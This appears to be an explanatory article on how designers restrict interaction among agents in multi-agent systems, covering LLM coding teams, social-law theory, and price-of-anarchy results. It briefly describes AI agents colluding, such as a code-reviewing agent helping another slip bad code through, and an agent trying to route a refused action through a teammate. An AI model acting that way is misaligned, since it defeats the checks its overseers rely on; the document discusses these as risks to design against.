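# Constrained autonomy in multi-agent systems: how much to restrict the way agents interact

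## What it means to restrict how agents interact

An agent, in computing, is a program, robot or AI model that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Several agents acting in a shared environment make up a multi-agent system, whether or not they share a goal. Examples include the robots in a warehouse, the pricing programs of rival petrol stations, and groups of large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) that edit files, run commands and send each other messages. Researchers have studied multi-agent systems for decades, and *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties that the field's classic literature requires of an agent: autonomy, reactivity to changes in the environment, initiative in pursuing goals, and the ability to deal with other agents. It also reports a dispute over whether LLM-based systems qualify, since developers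 often train language models to answer users, not to deal with other agents.

The builder of a multi-agent system has to decide how much to restrict the way agents interact. An interaction boundary is any such restriction, whether on which other agents an agent may interact with or on what it may see, do or decide.

A group of AI agents writing a program together is a good example, because several people have built one and described it in detail. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one from early 2026. He had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Each copy worked in its own container (a sealed-off environment on the computer) and merged its finished changes into a shared repository. An agent claimed a task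 by writing a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. The agents had little other coordination. After two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, they had produced a compiler of 100,000 lines that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

### Four things a designer can restrict

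Messages are the most visible of the four. The pattern of who may send messages to whom is the system's topology, which *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) represents as a set of pairs. In the "independent" pattern, agents have no contact with their peers, and each reports to an aggregator that only joins the results together. In the "centralized" pattern, every pair contains the orchestrator, the agent that divides a task among the others and combines their results. The "decentralized" pattern includes every possible pair, and the "hybrid" pattern has the orchestrator's links plus some links between peers. The difference in the number of links grows quickly as agents are added: an orchestrator with 16 workers needs 16 links, while 16 agents that can all message each other have 120.

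Carlini's agents had no such links, but each could read the code, lock files and progress notes that the others left in the repository. Limiting whom an agent may talk to is therefore different from limiting what it may see. In *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, Barber and Martin (2002) distinguish three ways for one agent to intervene in another's work: changing the environment, influencing the other's beliefs, or determining the other's goals and tasks. Closing the message channel leaves the first way open. A system can also let agents talk freely while limiting what they see. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental feature in which a lead agent starts a team of others. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, any teammate can message any other by name, but none of them receives the lead's earlier conversation with the user.

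Restrictions can also limit what an agent may do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for an agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can talk to. In the compiler project, an agent could run any command inside its container without asking, but had no internet access. Limits on single agents can fail once the agents interact, because an agent that lacks a permission may be able to get one that has it to act on its behalf. In Anthropic's tool, an agent that is refused an action can't get around the check by passing the action to a teammate.

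A restriction on actions can also take the form of a social law, a rule that the designer fixes before the system runs and assumes every agent will obey, such as "Don't start a task that another agent has locked." Stating such a rule is different from enforcing it, which means detecting breaches and blocking or penalising them. In Carlini's project, the version-control software blocked breaches. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an early design at Cursor, another maker of programming tools, in which agents also claimed tasks by locking them, but nothing enforced the rule, so an agent could update the shared file without taking the lock.

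The last question is who decides on tasks and roles. Barber and Martin treat this as the primary dimension of an agent's autonomy because, they argue, any oversight with a practical effect has to work through it. In a Claude Code team, the lead can assign tasks, or a teammate can take the next free one from a shared list. Carlini let his agents choose their tasks, and they mostly took whatever problem seemed most obvious. But he assigned some roles himself, telling one agent to merge duplicate code, another to make the compiler faster, and another to work on the documentation.

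### Three arrangements

Control, in the broad sense of directing and restricting agents, has three familiar forms. One is hierarchical control, in which one agent or designer assigns the work and can overrule the rest. A later design by Lin works this way. Planner agents study the code and create tasks, worker agents carry them out without coordinating with each other, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

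Under unconstrained interaction the agents choose their own tasks, roles and dealings, with no rule about one another. None of these programming teams went quite that far, but one can get there from Carlini's project by deleting the locks and the special roles, which leaves sixteen agents, one repository and an instruction to write a compiler. (Researchers were already setting these two extremes against each other in 1995.)

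Bounded autonomy means that a few limits come from outside and the agents decide everything else. Carlini's actual set-up fits this description: it had locks, containers and, near the end, automatic tests that kept new code from breaking old code. The phrase has recently caught on in business software too. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) uses it in a narrower sense, mostly about the actions an AI model may take inside a company's systems.

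Systems can fall between these three arrangements. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, puts control, information flow, role delegation and communication structure on separate axes, each of them a spectrum. He concedes that the axes are not fully independent, but a system can have a hierarchy of authority without routing messages through a hierarchy. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), which describes a system for developing economic theory, shows how far control and communication can vary separately. Like Carlini's agents, the system's agents never message one another. They read the files that earlier agents have written, but they have no say in whether they run. The software fixes the order of the stages, and a human has to confirm any recommendation from a check to go back to an earlier stage.

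| System | Messages | Sight | Actions | Tasks and roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's compiler team | None | All shared code and notes | Anything inside the container | Agents pick tasks; some roles fixed |
| Anthropic's Claude Code teams | Any agent to any other | Project files, but not the lead's history | Depends on tools and permissions | Lead assigns, or agents claim |
| *pAI-Econ-claude* | None | Files from earlier stages | Produce one assigned output | Fixed order of stages |

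*pAI-Econ-claude* justifies its strictness on the grounds that no outside check can verify a whole piece of economic theory. Letting agents allocate the tasks would therefore add ways to fail without adding a signal that reliably catches the failures. This is a designer's argument, not a measurement, but it fits the compiler case. There, each agent could use test suites to check whether its code worked, and Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment.

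Mixed designs are common. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of LLM-based systems, describes a family of "hybrid" designs that centralise strategy but let lower-level agents decide how to carry it out. This mixing complicates any comparison between teams. If a team with an orchestrator and no contact between workers beats a team of equals who talk freely, the result could be due to the orchestrator, the lack of contact, or both. Kim and colleagues chose their four patterns to separate these effects. The independent team has neither an orchestrator nor contact between peers, the centralized team has only an orchestrator, the decentralized team has only contact between peers, and the hybrid team has both.

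A team also has to justify itself against no team at all. The single-agent baseline is the result that one agent gets alone on the same task with a comparable computing budget. To keep the budgets comparable, Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps, so that the lone agent got more rounds of reasoning than any single member of a team. The extra work that a team spends on its internal dealings is its coordination overhead, which they calculate as

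$$O = \frac{T_{\text{team}} - T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{single}}} \times 100\%$$

where $T$ is the number of reasoning turns. If one agent needs 20 turns for a job and a team needs 50, the overhead is 150%. A team can of course be worth that price, if it solves more of the tasks.

### Shared goals, competing goals and three ways to fail

The 16 compiler agents all worked for one person on one job, but many agents deal with others that have a different principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for). A shopping assistant and a shop's sales agent are one example. Carlini could have put an orchestrator in charge of his whole team, but nobody can do that with the agents of two competing firms unless both firms, or a regulator, grant the authority.

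*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how the agents' objectives relate to each other.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. Agents share a goal in this sense if they win or lose together, as teammates do, but not if each wants the same prize for itself. When Carlini's agents began to compile the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote each other's changes, though none had anything to gain from doing so. Hammond and colleagues produced a purer case by training two language models on different driving conventions. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for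 models without the special training. Because the experimenters built in the conflict, the result shows that agents with the same aim can fail in this way, but it is little evidence of how common such failures are.

Conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ. Hammond and colleagues define it more broadly than usual, as any outcome among agents with partly overlapping goals that could be improved for at least one agent without making another worse off. War and overfishing both count. In one of their examples, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which benefits the user only if other people's assistants don't all do the same. Conflict in this sense can't arise between agents whose goals are completely opposed, because any gain for one is a loss for another.

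Collusion is unwanted cooperation. The standard case is a market in which rival sellers' pricing programs settle on high prices at the buyers' expense. It could also happen in a programming team where one agent writes code and another reviews it. The review is useful only if the reviewer doesn't help the writer get bad code through.

A restriction that cures one of these failures can feed another. Agents with identical goals can solve many coordination problems simply by talking: one announces what it will do, the others fall in with it, and nobody has a reason to lie. Open the same channel between rival sellers and they have a means of agreeing on a price. Hammond and colleagues also expect the problems to age differently. Miscoordination should tend to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other, whereas greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse.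 (They treat failures that come from plain incompetence, or from an attacker exploiting a weakness, separately from all three.)

### Independence from the user and independence from other agents

In *Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems*, Carabelea, Boissier and Florea (2004) found no commonly agreed definition of autonomy. Two meanings are especially easy to confuse.

The first is independence from the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades it by the part that the user plays:

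1. Operator: the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: user and agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent takes the lead, and asks the user for advice and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential.
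5. Observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

An agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to ask before every step, while a simple program that runs calculations all day without supervision has a lot.

The second meaning is independence from other agents, which is what restrictions on interaction limit. An agent can have more of one kind of independence than the other. Carlini's agents worked without a human at their side, close to the observer level, but the locks constrained them with respect to one another. In a Claude Code team, a human may have to approve individual actions, while the teammates message each other and claim tasks freely. The scale covers some relationships between agents, because the essay defines a "user" as anyone who makes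 the initial request, including another AI agent. An orchestrator is in that sense the user of its workers. But two equal agents that share a repository are not each other's users, so the scale doesn't cover the rules between them.

Barber and Martin define an agent's autonomy as the degree to which its decisions about how to pursue a goal are free from intervention by any other agent, human or not. This definition covers both meanings, and they apply it to each goal separately. Their example is a thermostat, which keeps a room within a temperature range on its own but doesn't choose the temperature. Similarly, the compiler agents chose which bug to fix next but not whether to write a compiler.

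The evidence on how much freedom agents should have in their interactions comes from mathematical theory, controlled experiments, observation of working systems, incident reports and published guidance. The theory came decades before the rest, and it began with rules that a designer fixes before the agents act.

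## Theory: rules fixed before the agents act

Around 1990, a project at Stanford aimed to fill a planned building with about a hundred mobile robots. Members of a department would program the robots individually, much as they used their workstations. Robots that share a building get in each other's way when their paths cross or when one carries off an object that another needs. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) cite this project to argue that neither of the two obvious remedies is good enough.

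One remedy is to have a single programmer write the programs for all the robots. But one person is unlikely to control a hundred robots that belong to different people, and would have to revise the programs each time a robot joined or left. The programmer would also still need a way to keep the robots apart.

Alternatively, everyone can program as they like, and the robots can resolve conflicts as they arise, by appealing to a central controller or by negotiating. But there may be so many conflicts that the controller can't keep up with the requests, or the robots have to negotiate at every step. If every robot instead keeps to the right of the path, there are no head-on collisions, and the robots don't have to negotiate or consult a controller to avoid them.

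Shoham and Tennenholtz treat both remedies as extreme forms of social law. The single programmer's instructions are a law that dictates every action, and the free-for-all is a "vacuous law" that forbids nothing. Useful laws lie on the continuum between them. The two ends correspond roughly to hierarchical control and unconstrained interaction, and the middle to bounded autonomy. (Only roughly, because their free-for-all still lets robots call in a referee once a conflict has arisen.)

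### Two traffic laws for robots on a grid

Their main example is an idealised warehouse. The floor is an $n$ by $n$ grid, where $n$ is even, with $m$ robots on it. In each unit of time a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and two robots collide if they are in the same cell. The robots receive destinations at random times. A move takes one unit of time and one of energy, except that the first move after a stop takes $c$ units of each, where $c$ is greater than 1.

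Suppose that the robots can't sense each other. One law that works sends every robot round a fixed loop that winds through all the cells, without stopping. Since all the robots move at the same speed, none can catch up with another. Each reaches its destination in a number of steps on the order of $n^2$, even if it receives new destinations on the way. This loop law dictates every move, so it sits at the single-programmer end of the continuum. It is also slow, because a robot may have to tour the whole grid to reach a neighbouring cell.

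A better law requires robots that can sense others one cell away. Even then, familiar traffic rules can fail. If every robot gives way to robots coming from its right, four that meet at a crossing may wait for each other forever. Letting only one robot move at a time would prevent collisions, but with ten robots a trip would take about ten times as long.

Shoham and Tennenholtz instead lay a coarse grid of one-way lanes over the fine one, dividing the floor into squares of $2m$ by $2m$ cells. Their lane law works as follows:

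1. Traffic in the coarse rows runs right in odd rows and left in even ones. In the coarse columns it runs down in odd columns and up in even ones.
2. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority.
3. A robot may turn from a row into a column, or the reverse, only $k$ times before it leaves the lanes, where $k$ is a small constant.
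4. To reach a cell inside a square, a robot enters along the square's lowest row and waits for $2n + ckm$ units of time. It then crosses to the opposite corner in exactly $4m-2$ steps, by a route of its choice, and leaves along a fixed path.

The last rule keeps the robots from colliding inside a square. No route across is shorter than $4m-2$ steps, so each step brings a robot closer to the far corner. A robot that set out earlier is therefore always closer to that corner than one that set out later, and the two can't be in the same cell.

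Shoham and Tennenholtz prove two theorems about the lane law, for a number of robots on the order of $\sqrt{n}$. The robots never collide. And if a robot could reach its destination in $t$ steps with the grid to itself, then under the law it has a plan that takes

$$t + 2n + o(n)$$

units of time, where $o(n)$ stands for terms that become negligible next to $n$ as the grid grows. For distant destinations the energy is $t + o(t)$, hardly more than the robot would need alone, because a robot can switch itself off during the long wait.

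On a 100 by 100 grid, $\sqrt{n}$ is 10, so an example could have ten robots and squares of 20 by 20 cells. Under the loop law, a trip from one cell to another and back always takes one full circuit of 10,000 steps, however close together the cells are. Under the lane law, a one-way trip that would take 100 steps alone takes about 300, so the round trip takes about 600. The terms that the theorem neglects are noticeable at this size. Crossing a square takes 38 steps, and if $c$ and $k$ are both 2, $ckm$ adds 40 to the wait. But even with 150 extra steps each way, the lane law would be about eleven times as fast as the loop law.

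Without the long wait, a trip takes only about $ct$ units of time, or 150 for the 100-step trip if $c$ is 1.5. However, the robots stop and start more often, which uses energy. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore suggest that robots that can accelerate quickly using little energy may be more useful than a sophisticated communication system.

The lane law leaves some decisions to the robots. A robot with several errands can choose their order by criteria that neither the designer nor the other robots know. How much of this freedom a law can allow depends on the traffic. For grids with almost $n$ robots, Shoham and Tennenholtz offer a stricter law, under which all robots cross the whole floor from bottom right to top left by any shortest route and then return along the edge. A robot reaches each destination in at most $4n$ units of time, or 400 on the 100 by 100 grid, and needs no sensors. But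 a robot with several errands may not be able to fit them all into one crossing and would then have to make another circuit.

### Finding a useful law

A law that forbade all movement would also prevent collisions. To exclude such cases, Shoham and Tennenholtz define what makes a law useful. Each agent has a set of states and a set of actions. A social law is a set of pairs $(a, \varphi)$, where $a$ is an action and $\varphi$ describes the states in which the law forbids it, such as "enter the junction" and "another robot got here first". A legal plan picks a permitted action in every state. The designer also names some *focal states*, which are the states that agents may start from or want to reach. A law is useful if

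$$\text{for all focal states } s_1, s_2 \text{ there is a legal plan that always leads from } s_1 \text{ to } s_2,$$

whatever the other agents do within the law.

A prohibition affects this condition in two ways. It makes the other agents more predictable, which helps an agent to plan, but it also takes an option away from the agent itself. Moses and Tennenholtz, in *Artificial Social Systems*, call the search for the right compromise the golden mean problem. For two agents, one version asks for a set $\bar S$ of permitted strategies such that

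$$\text{for every acceptable goal } g \text{ there is an } s \in \bar S \text{ with } u_g(s,\sigma) \ge \varepsilon \text{ for all } \sigma \in \bar S.$$

Here $u_g(s,\sigma)$ is the payoff to an agent with goal $g$ that plays $s$ while the other plays $\sigma$, and $\varepsilon$ is the lowest payoff that the designer will accept. Enlarging $\bar S$ gives an agent more strategies to choose from, but the one it chooses must then earn at least $\varepsilon$ against more strategies by the other agent. So neither forbidding more strategies nor permitting more reliably improves a law.

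Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete. A designer can quickly check a proposed law together with the plans agents would follow under it, but no known method finds such a law quickly in every case. The proof uses an agent that must pass through a chain of states, with a few actions that might achieve each step. An action works only if the law forbids its opposite, but another step may need that opposite action. Choosing prohibitions that keep every step possible amounts to solving 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic.

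Moses and Tennenholtz see the result as partly good news for designers, because easy checking makes trial and error feasible. The designer does this work once, before the system runs, usually with more time and computing power than the agents will have during a conflict. A designer can also make the problem easier by changing the surroundings, for example by adding traffic lights. The hardness still limits how large a system anyone can expect to solve exactly.

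Some systems are easier. Let $N$ be the number of states an agent can be in, and suppose that the number of transitions that could change any one state is at most on the order of $\log N$. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that a fast method (one whose running time is polynomial in $N$) then exists if three more conditions hold:

- The number of focal states stays below a fixed constant.
- Between any two focal states there is a plan that always passes through the same sequence of states.
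- Between any two focal states there is a plan of at most about $\log N / \log\log N$ steps.

If any one of these conditions is dropped without a replacement, the problem is NP-complete again. The limit on plan length is severe. For an agent with a million states, it is about five steps, up to a constant factor. Shoham and Tennenholtz do not say how many real systems meet these conditions.

Another way to get a fast method is to build agents out of parts. A robot with 20 on-off components has about a million states, but a designer can consider each component separately. If each component depends on only a few laws (a law about closing windows doesn't affect where the robot is), the designer can again find a useful law in polynomial time.

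All this assumes that the designer can list the states, the actions and their effects. A warehouse operator may be able to do that, but nobody can do it for sixteen language models that edit a shared repository. There, the designer can use the theory to explain why a rule works but not to compute the best one. Moses and Tennenholtz offer a rule of thumb that needs less information. The designer identifies the few basic tasks that agents perform all the time and writes a routine for each that is bound to succeed as long as all the agents follow the routines. In their example, filling a glass of water, the ordinary routine is to go to the sink and fill the glass, which may leave a weak or slow agent thirsty on a busy day. The social routine is to join the queue first. Carlini's compiler agents did much the same when they claimed a task with a lock file before starting on it.

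### Choosing among useful laws

Many systems have several useful laws. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, propose two ways of choosing between them. A useful law is *minimal* if no other useful law permits everything it permits and more. A law is *simpler* than another if agents have to tell fewer kinds of situation apart to obey it.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz compare laws for automated vehicles that move between stations on a ring. Each vehicle can see whether the two stations ahead of it and the two behind it are free. One law requires every vehicle to always move clockwise, so none collide and each reaches any station within one lap. This is as simple as a law can be, because a vehicle does the same thing in every situation and doesn't need its sensors. But it is far from minimal. They replace it with two prohibitions: a vehicle may not stand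 still if another is directly behind it, and it may not reverse unless both stations behind it are free. The vehicles can now wait and back up but still can't collide. Relaxing either prohibition would require tightening the law somewhere else.

The looser law has a drawback. It requires vehicles to distinguish three situations, so a vehicle with a faulty sensor can break the law by accident. Overtaking on a two-lane road involves a similar tradeoff. The usual rule permits overtaking when nothing is coming the other way, which works if drivers can see. For someone driving at night with unreliable headlamps, a ban on overtaking may be better.

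Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that no law for the ring is both minimal and simple. They find a law for a grid that is both, and it closely resembles the law for crowded floors. Robots travel in fixed directions along the edges of the grid, and inside it they may choose to go left or up.

Their other example is a group of software processes that has to agree on a value, 0 or 1, by a deadline. The obvious law appoints one process as the "general", which picks a value and broadcasts it for the rest to adopt. Under the minimal law, any process may speak first, as long as it truthfully reports its own starting value. The general remains as a fallback and has to speak only if everyone is still silent just before the deadline. By the deadline, all processes adopt the majority value from the first round of messages.

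Fitoussi and Tennenholtz expect minimal laws to cope better when goals or surroundings change, since agents have more ways to adapt. But they accept that where flexibility matters little, a designer may prefer to leave agents hardly any choice. Minimal laws can also be hard to find. Even deciding whether a single prohibition can be removed is NP-hard, because the designer has to work out whether the other agents could still plan around the newly permitted action. A fast method exists when there are two agents and each has a set plan that must remain possible. For each agent, the designer checks every action the other might take and forbids only those that would prevent the first from carrying out its plan.

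A law with few prohibitions can still greatly disrupt agents that already have habits. In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge therefore prefer the law that changes the system least, because people accept small changes more readily. Their simplest measure counts how many state transitions a law removes. They note that this can mislead, since removing one of several interchangeable options counts as a change even if it makes no difference to what the system can do.

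### Measuring what a law is worth

In the warehouse example, a law is either useful or not. This yes-or-no test is too coarse if actions can go wrong by chance or agents collect rewards of different sizes. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to such settings by giving each law two numbers.

The first, $E$, is what an agent can expect to earn under the law if it plans as though it were alone, with all the others following some default behaviour such as standing still. Fernandez and colleagues call this the agent's "guaranteed utility", although they point out that it is not guaranteed once the others start to move. The second, $\alpha$, corrects for this. It is the fraction of $E$ that an agent is still sure to earn, on average, when every agent obeys the law and follows a plan of this kind. The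 product $\alpha E$ is therefore a lower bound on the agent's expected earnings, and a designer can use it to compare laws. Suppose a strict speed limit gives $E = 50$ and $\alpha = 1$, while a looser one gives $E = 80$ and $\alpha = 0.7$. The looser limit is better because its lower bound is 56 rather than 50, even though it leaves more room for agents to interfere with each other.

To calculate $\alpha$, a designer proceeds as follows:

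1. For each agent $i$, solve the planning problem in which the others follow their default behaviour. This gives $E_i$ and a list of the best actions in every state, including ties.
2. For each agent $i$, restrict all agents to the actions on their lists, and find the combination of choices that is worst for $i$. Call what $i$ earns in that case $F_i$.
3. Take the smallest ratio over all agents:

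$$\alpha = \min_i \frac{F_i}{E_i}$$

The ties matter a great deal, as in this example on a two-by-two grid. A blue agent starts in the north-west corner and earns 1 for reaching the south-east. A red agent starts in the south-east and earns 1 for reaching the north-west. If they meet, both are stuck and earn nothing. Each has two equally short routes, and if each picked one at random, they would collide half the time. Without a law, neither agent can be sure of earning anything. If the law permits only clockwise moves, blue travels through the north-east corner, red travels through the south-west, and both earn 1. The law doesn't lengthen either agent's route, since it only removes a choice between two equally short ones. A law that permitted only anticlockwise moves would work equally well.

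Fernandez and colleagues ran the calculation on longer grids, still two cells wide. Agents that had to swap corners got low values of $\alpha$ even when moves always succeeded. A clockwise rule brought $\alpha$ back up to 1 in that case, but no rule could guarantee an $\alpha$ of 1 when moves sometimes failed.

They then gave the agents a choice of speed. A fast move cost 1 but could slip into the wrong cell, a slow move cost 2 and never slipped, and a collision cost 100. When fast moves worked perfectly, a law that made everyone go slowly was a useless restriction. When fast moves succeeded only 60% or 80% of the time, its value depended on the task:

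| What the two agents have to do | Effect of the go-slow rule |
|---|---|
| Travel in the same direction, in separate lanes | No difference in cost |
| Travel in opposite directions, in separate lanes | Lower cost |
| Swap corners, with the clockwise rule also in force | Lower cost on short grids, higher cost on long ones |
| Swap corners, without the clockwise rule | Higher cost, and no gain in $\alpha$ |

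The last row is a warning for designers because going slowly prevents slips, which are not the main problem when two agents may choose routes that cross. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that a more selective rule, such as slowing down only when another agent is near, might do better.

These are toy environments with two agents, and the method needs a complete model of how actions affect the world. Agents may also have different values of $\alpha E$ and so favour different laws, which leaves open the political question of how to weigh their interests against each other.

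### Agents that don't obey

Every result so far assumes that all agents obey the rules. The robots under the loop law are blind, so if one breaks the law by stopping, the robot behind runs into it. Shoham and Tennenholtz ask how vulnerable such a society would be to "rogue agents", but leave the question for later work. Moses and Tennenholtz also leave out the agents' incentives to cooperate.

The assumption that agents will follow the rules is hard to reconcile with the case for social laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz reject the idea of a single programmer because the robots will have many programmers, who may want different things and answer to different users. A robot that cuts across the lanes while the others keep to them may arrive sooner. An agent that a company builds to serve its customers has no reason to follow a rule for the common good unless following it also serves those customers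 or breaking it harms them.

If that is right, a designer who doesn't control the agents should look for rules that each agent benefits from following. Auctions are the standard example. Suppose agents for several courier firms bid for a delivery, and the lowest bidder gets the job at the price it named. A firm that could do the job for €40 will try to guess its rivals' bids, and may bid €48. If the winner is instead paid the second-lowest bid, the firm does best to bid its true cost of €40. A higher bid could lose it the job and wouldn't increase its payment if it won, while a lower bid could win it the job at a loss.

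Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, accepts that agents with different designers may find some laws irrational to follow, and looks for laws that they would keep anyway. He considers two agents that each choose one strategy, and he assumes that they are cautious: each wants the best possible result in the worst case. Let $\bar S$ and $\bar T$ be the strategies that the law permits to agents 1 and 2, and let $U_1$ be agent 1's payoff. Agent 1 has no reason to break the law if, for every forbidden strategy $s'$,

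$$\min_{t \in \bar T} U_1(s', t) \;\le\; \max_{s \in \bar S}\, \min_{t \in \bar T} U_1(s, t).$$

If agent 2 obeys the law, no forbidden strategy gives agent 1 a better worst case than its best permitted strategy does. A law is stable if the same holds for agent 2 when agent 1 obeys, and if all of an agent's permitted strategies guarantee that agent the same payoff.

His main finding is that giving agents some choice can make a law more stable. Imagine two investors with four options, A, B, C and D. If both stay with A and B, both do reasonably well. But if the law tells one investor to choose A, the other can exploit that by choosing D, and an investor who has to choose B can be exploited with C. So no law that prescribes one exact option to each investor is stable, while a law that only forbids C and D is. Suppose, as made-up numbers, that A and B always pay 1 against each other, while D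 pays 3 against A and 0 against B. Under the law that forbids only C and D, an investor tempted by D doesn't know whether the other will pick A or B, and so risks getting nothing.

The law's stability depends heavily on the assumption that agents are cautious. With these numbers, an investor who judged choices by their average payoff, and thought A and B equally likely, would expect 1.5 from D and break the law. Tennenholtz defends the assumption for agents that must guarantee a result, such as a contractor who has promised a customer a certain delivery. He shows that his basic result also holds for agents that try to minimise their regret. He doesn't establish how stable laws relate to the usual game theory of agents that maximise expected payoffs.

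Some situations have no stable law. In one of his games, one player always does better by matching the other's choice and the other always does better by avoiding a match, so one of them gains by breaking the law whatever it prescribes. Where stable laws exist, finding one is again NP-complete, although it becomes easy if one agent has very few strategies compared with the other.

Another reply is to accept that some agents will break the rules and ask how many offenders a system can survive. Fernandez and colleagues describe earlier work by Wooldridge and others on "robust normative systems", which measures this as $k$-robustness. A set of norms is $k$-robust if the system still functions when $k$ agents fail to comply for any reason, such as a broken sensor or selfishness. The loop law does badly by this standard, since one stalled robot is enough to cause a crash. Robots under the lane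 law can sense a stalled robot ahead and are allowed to stop behind it, so a breakdown in a lane should cause a traffic jam instead. Southey's *An Analysis of Social Laws in the Presence of Rogue Agents* uses experiments to test six types of rogue agent against an existing set of traffic laws for mobile robots, and suggests improvements to the laws.

A designer can also rely less on agents' obedience by enforcing the law, as the version-control software did with the locks in Carlini's project. Experiments with AI agents have since compared stated rules with enforced ones. Social laws are easier to enforce than some other rules because an observer can see whether an agent has used a forbidden option. A rule such as "choose A half the time, at random" is very hard to police, because nobody else can see whether the agent chose at random. But enforcement requires someone to observe the agents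 and have the power to act on what they see, which brings back some of the central control that social laws were supposed to make unnecessary.

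## Theory: the costs of free choice, central direction and partial control

If enforcing a law is expensive, the designer needs to know how much a system loses when its agents simply do what is best for themselves. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, a paper they first presented in 1999, proposed a way to measure this. They start from the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent can do better by changing its own choice alone. A system may have several equilibria, and the price of anarchy compares the worst of them with the best result that any planner could achieve:

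$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\text{cost of the worst Nash equilibrium}}{\text{lowest possible cost}}$$

A value of 1 means free choice does no harm. The agents in these models know the whole situation and can compute whatever they need, so any loss comes from their lack of coordination.

In the simplest case, two agents each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links, and the cost is the load on the busier link. If each agent tosses a coin, neither can gain by doing anything else. Half the time they pick the same link, so the busier link carries 1.5 units on average, compared with 1 if they used different links. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou prove that this ratio of 3/2 is the worst possible for two identical links, however many agents share them. A social law that assigned each agent its own link would remove this loss without making either agent worse off.

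### Two roads

Other losses persist even when every agent can predict exactly what the rest will do. The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers must travel from one town to another by one of two roads. The first road always takes an hour. The second takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the first. All the drivers therefore take the second road, and each trip takes an hour.

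A planner who sends a share $x$ down the second road and the rest down the first gets an average time of

$$C(x) = x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1 = x^2 - x + 1.$$

The average travel time is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where it is 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is $1 / (3/4) = 4/3$. A driver who switches to the first road makes the trip faster for everyone who stays on the second, but gains nothing.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2002), in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?*, prove that free choice makes the average travel time at most 4/3 of the best possible if the travel time on every road is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic. This limit holds for networks of any size and layout, but it depends on the condition on travel times. Suppose Pigou's second road takes $x^{10}$ hours, so that it flows freely until it is nearly full. The drivers still all take it and need an hour, but a planner who sends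 only 79% of them that way cuts the average to about 0.28 hours, for a ratio of 3.5. Higher powers increase the ratio without limit. Roughgarden and Tardos also prove a weaker guarantee for any travel times that are continuous and never fall as traffic grows. The total travel time under free choice is no more than that of the best possible routing of twice as much traffic.

Taking an option away from selfish agents can make all of them better off. In Braess's paradox, drivers choose between two routes, each with one road that takes an hour and one that takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the fraction of drivers on that road. They split evenly, and each trip takes 1.5 hours. Then a shortcut that takes no time is built between the two variable roads. A variable road never takes more than an hour, so every driver now uses both of them and the shortcut, and the trip takes 2 hours. Closing the shortcut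 is bounded autonomy with a single prohibition, and it saves every driver half an hour.

*On Information Controls* (2026) notes that hiding the shortcut from drivers would work as well as closing it, which is an argument for limiting what agents see. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies Braess's paradox to programs that learn by trial and error. If selfish learners do worse after their designer gives them more actions, the training may still be working correctly, because the larger game can have a worse equilibrium. Finding the harmful options is hard, and Roughgarden and Tardos cite a proof that even detecting the paradox in a network is computationally difficult.

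### Directing some of the traffic

A planner who controls only some of the drivers can still do a lot of good. On Pigou's original two roads, suppose the planner sends a share $b$ of all drivers down the fixed road, where $b$ is at most one half. The others take the variable road, which now takes $1-b$ hours. The average time is

$$C(b) = (1-b)^2 + b.$$

Directing a quarter of the drivers gives 0.8125 hours, and directing half gives 0.75, the optimum. Directing the first quarter therefore achieves three quarters of the possible gain.

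The directed drivers still take an hour, as they would without a planner. The others take 45 minutes when the planner directs a quarter of the traffic, and 30 when it directs half. Nobody is worse off, but each directed driver would rather be one of the free ones, so the planner needs to own the vehicles or have a way to enforce its directions.

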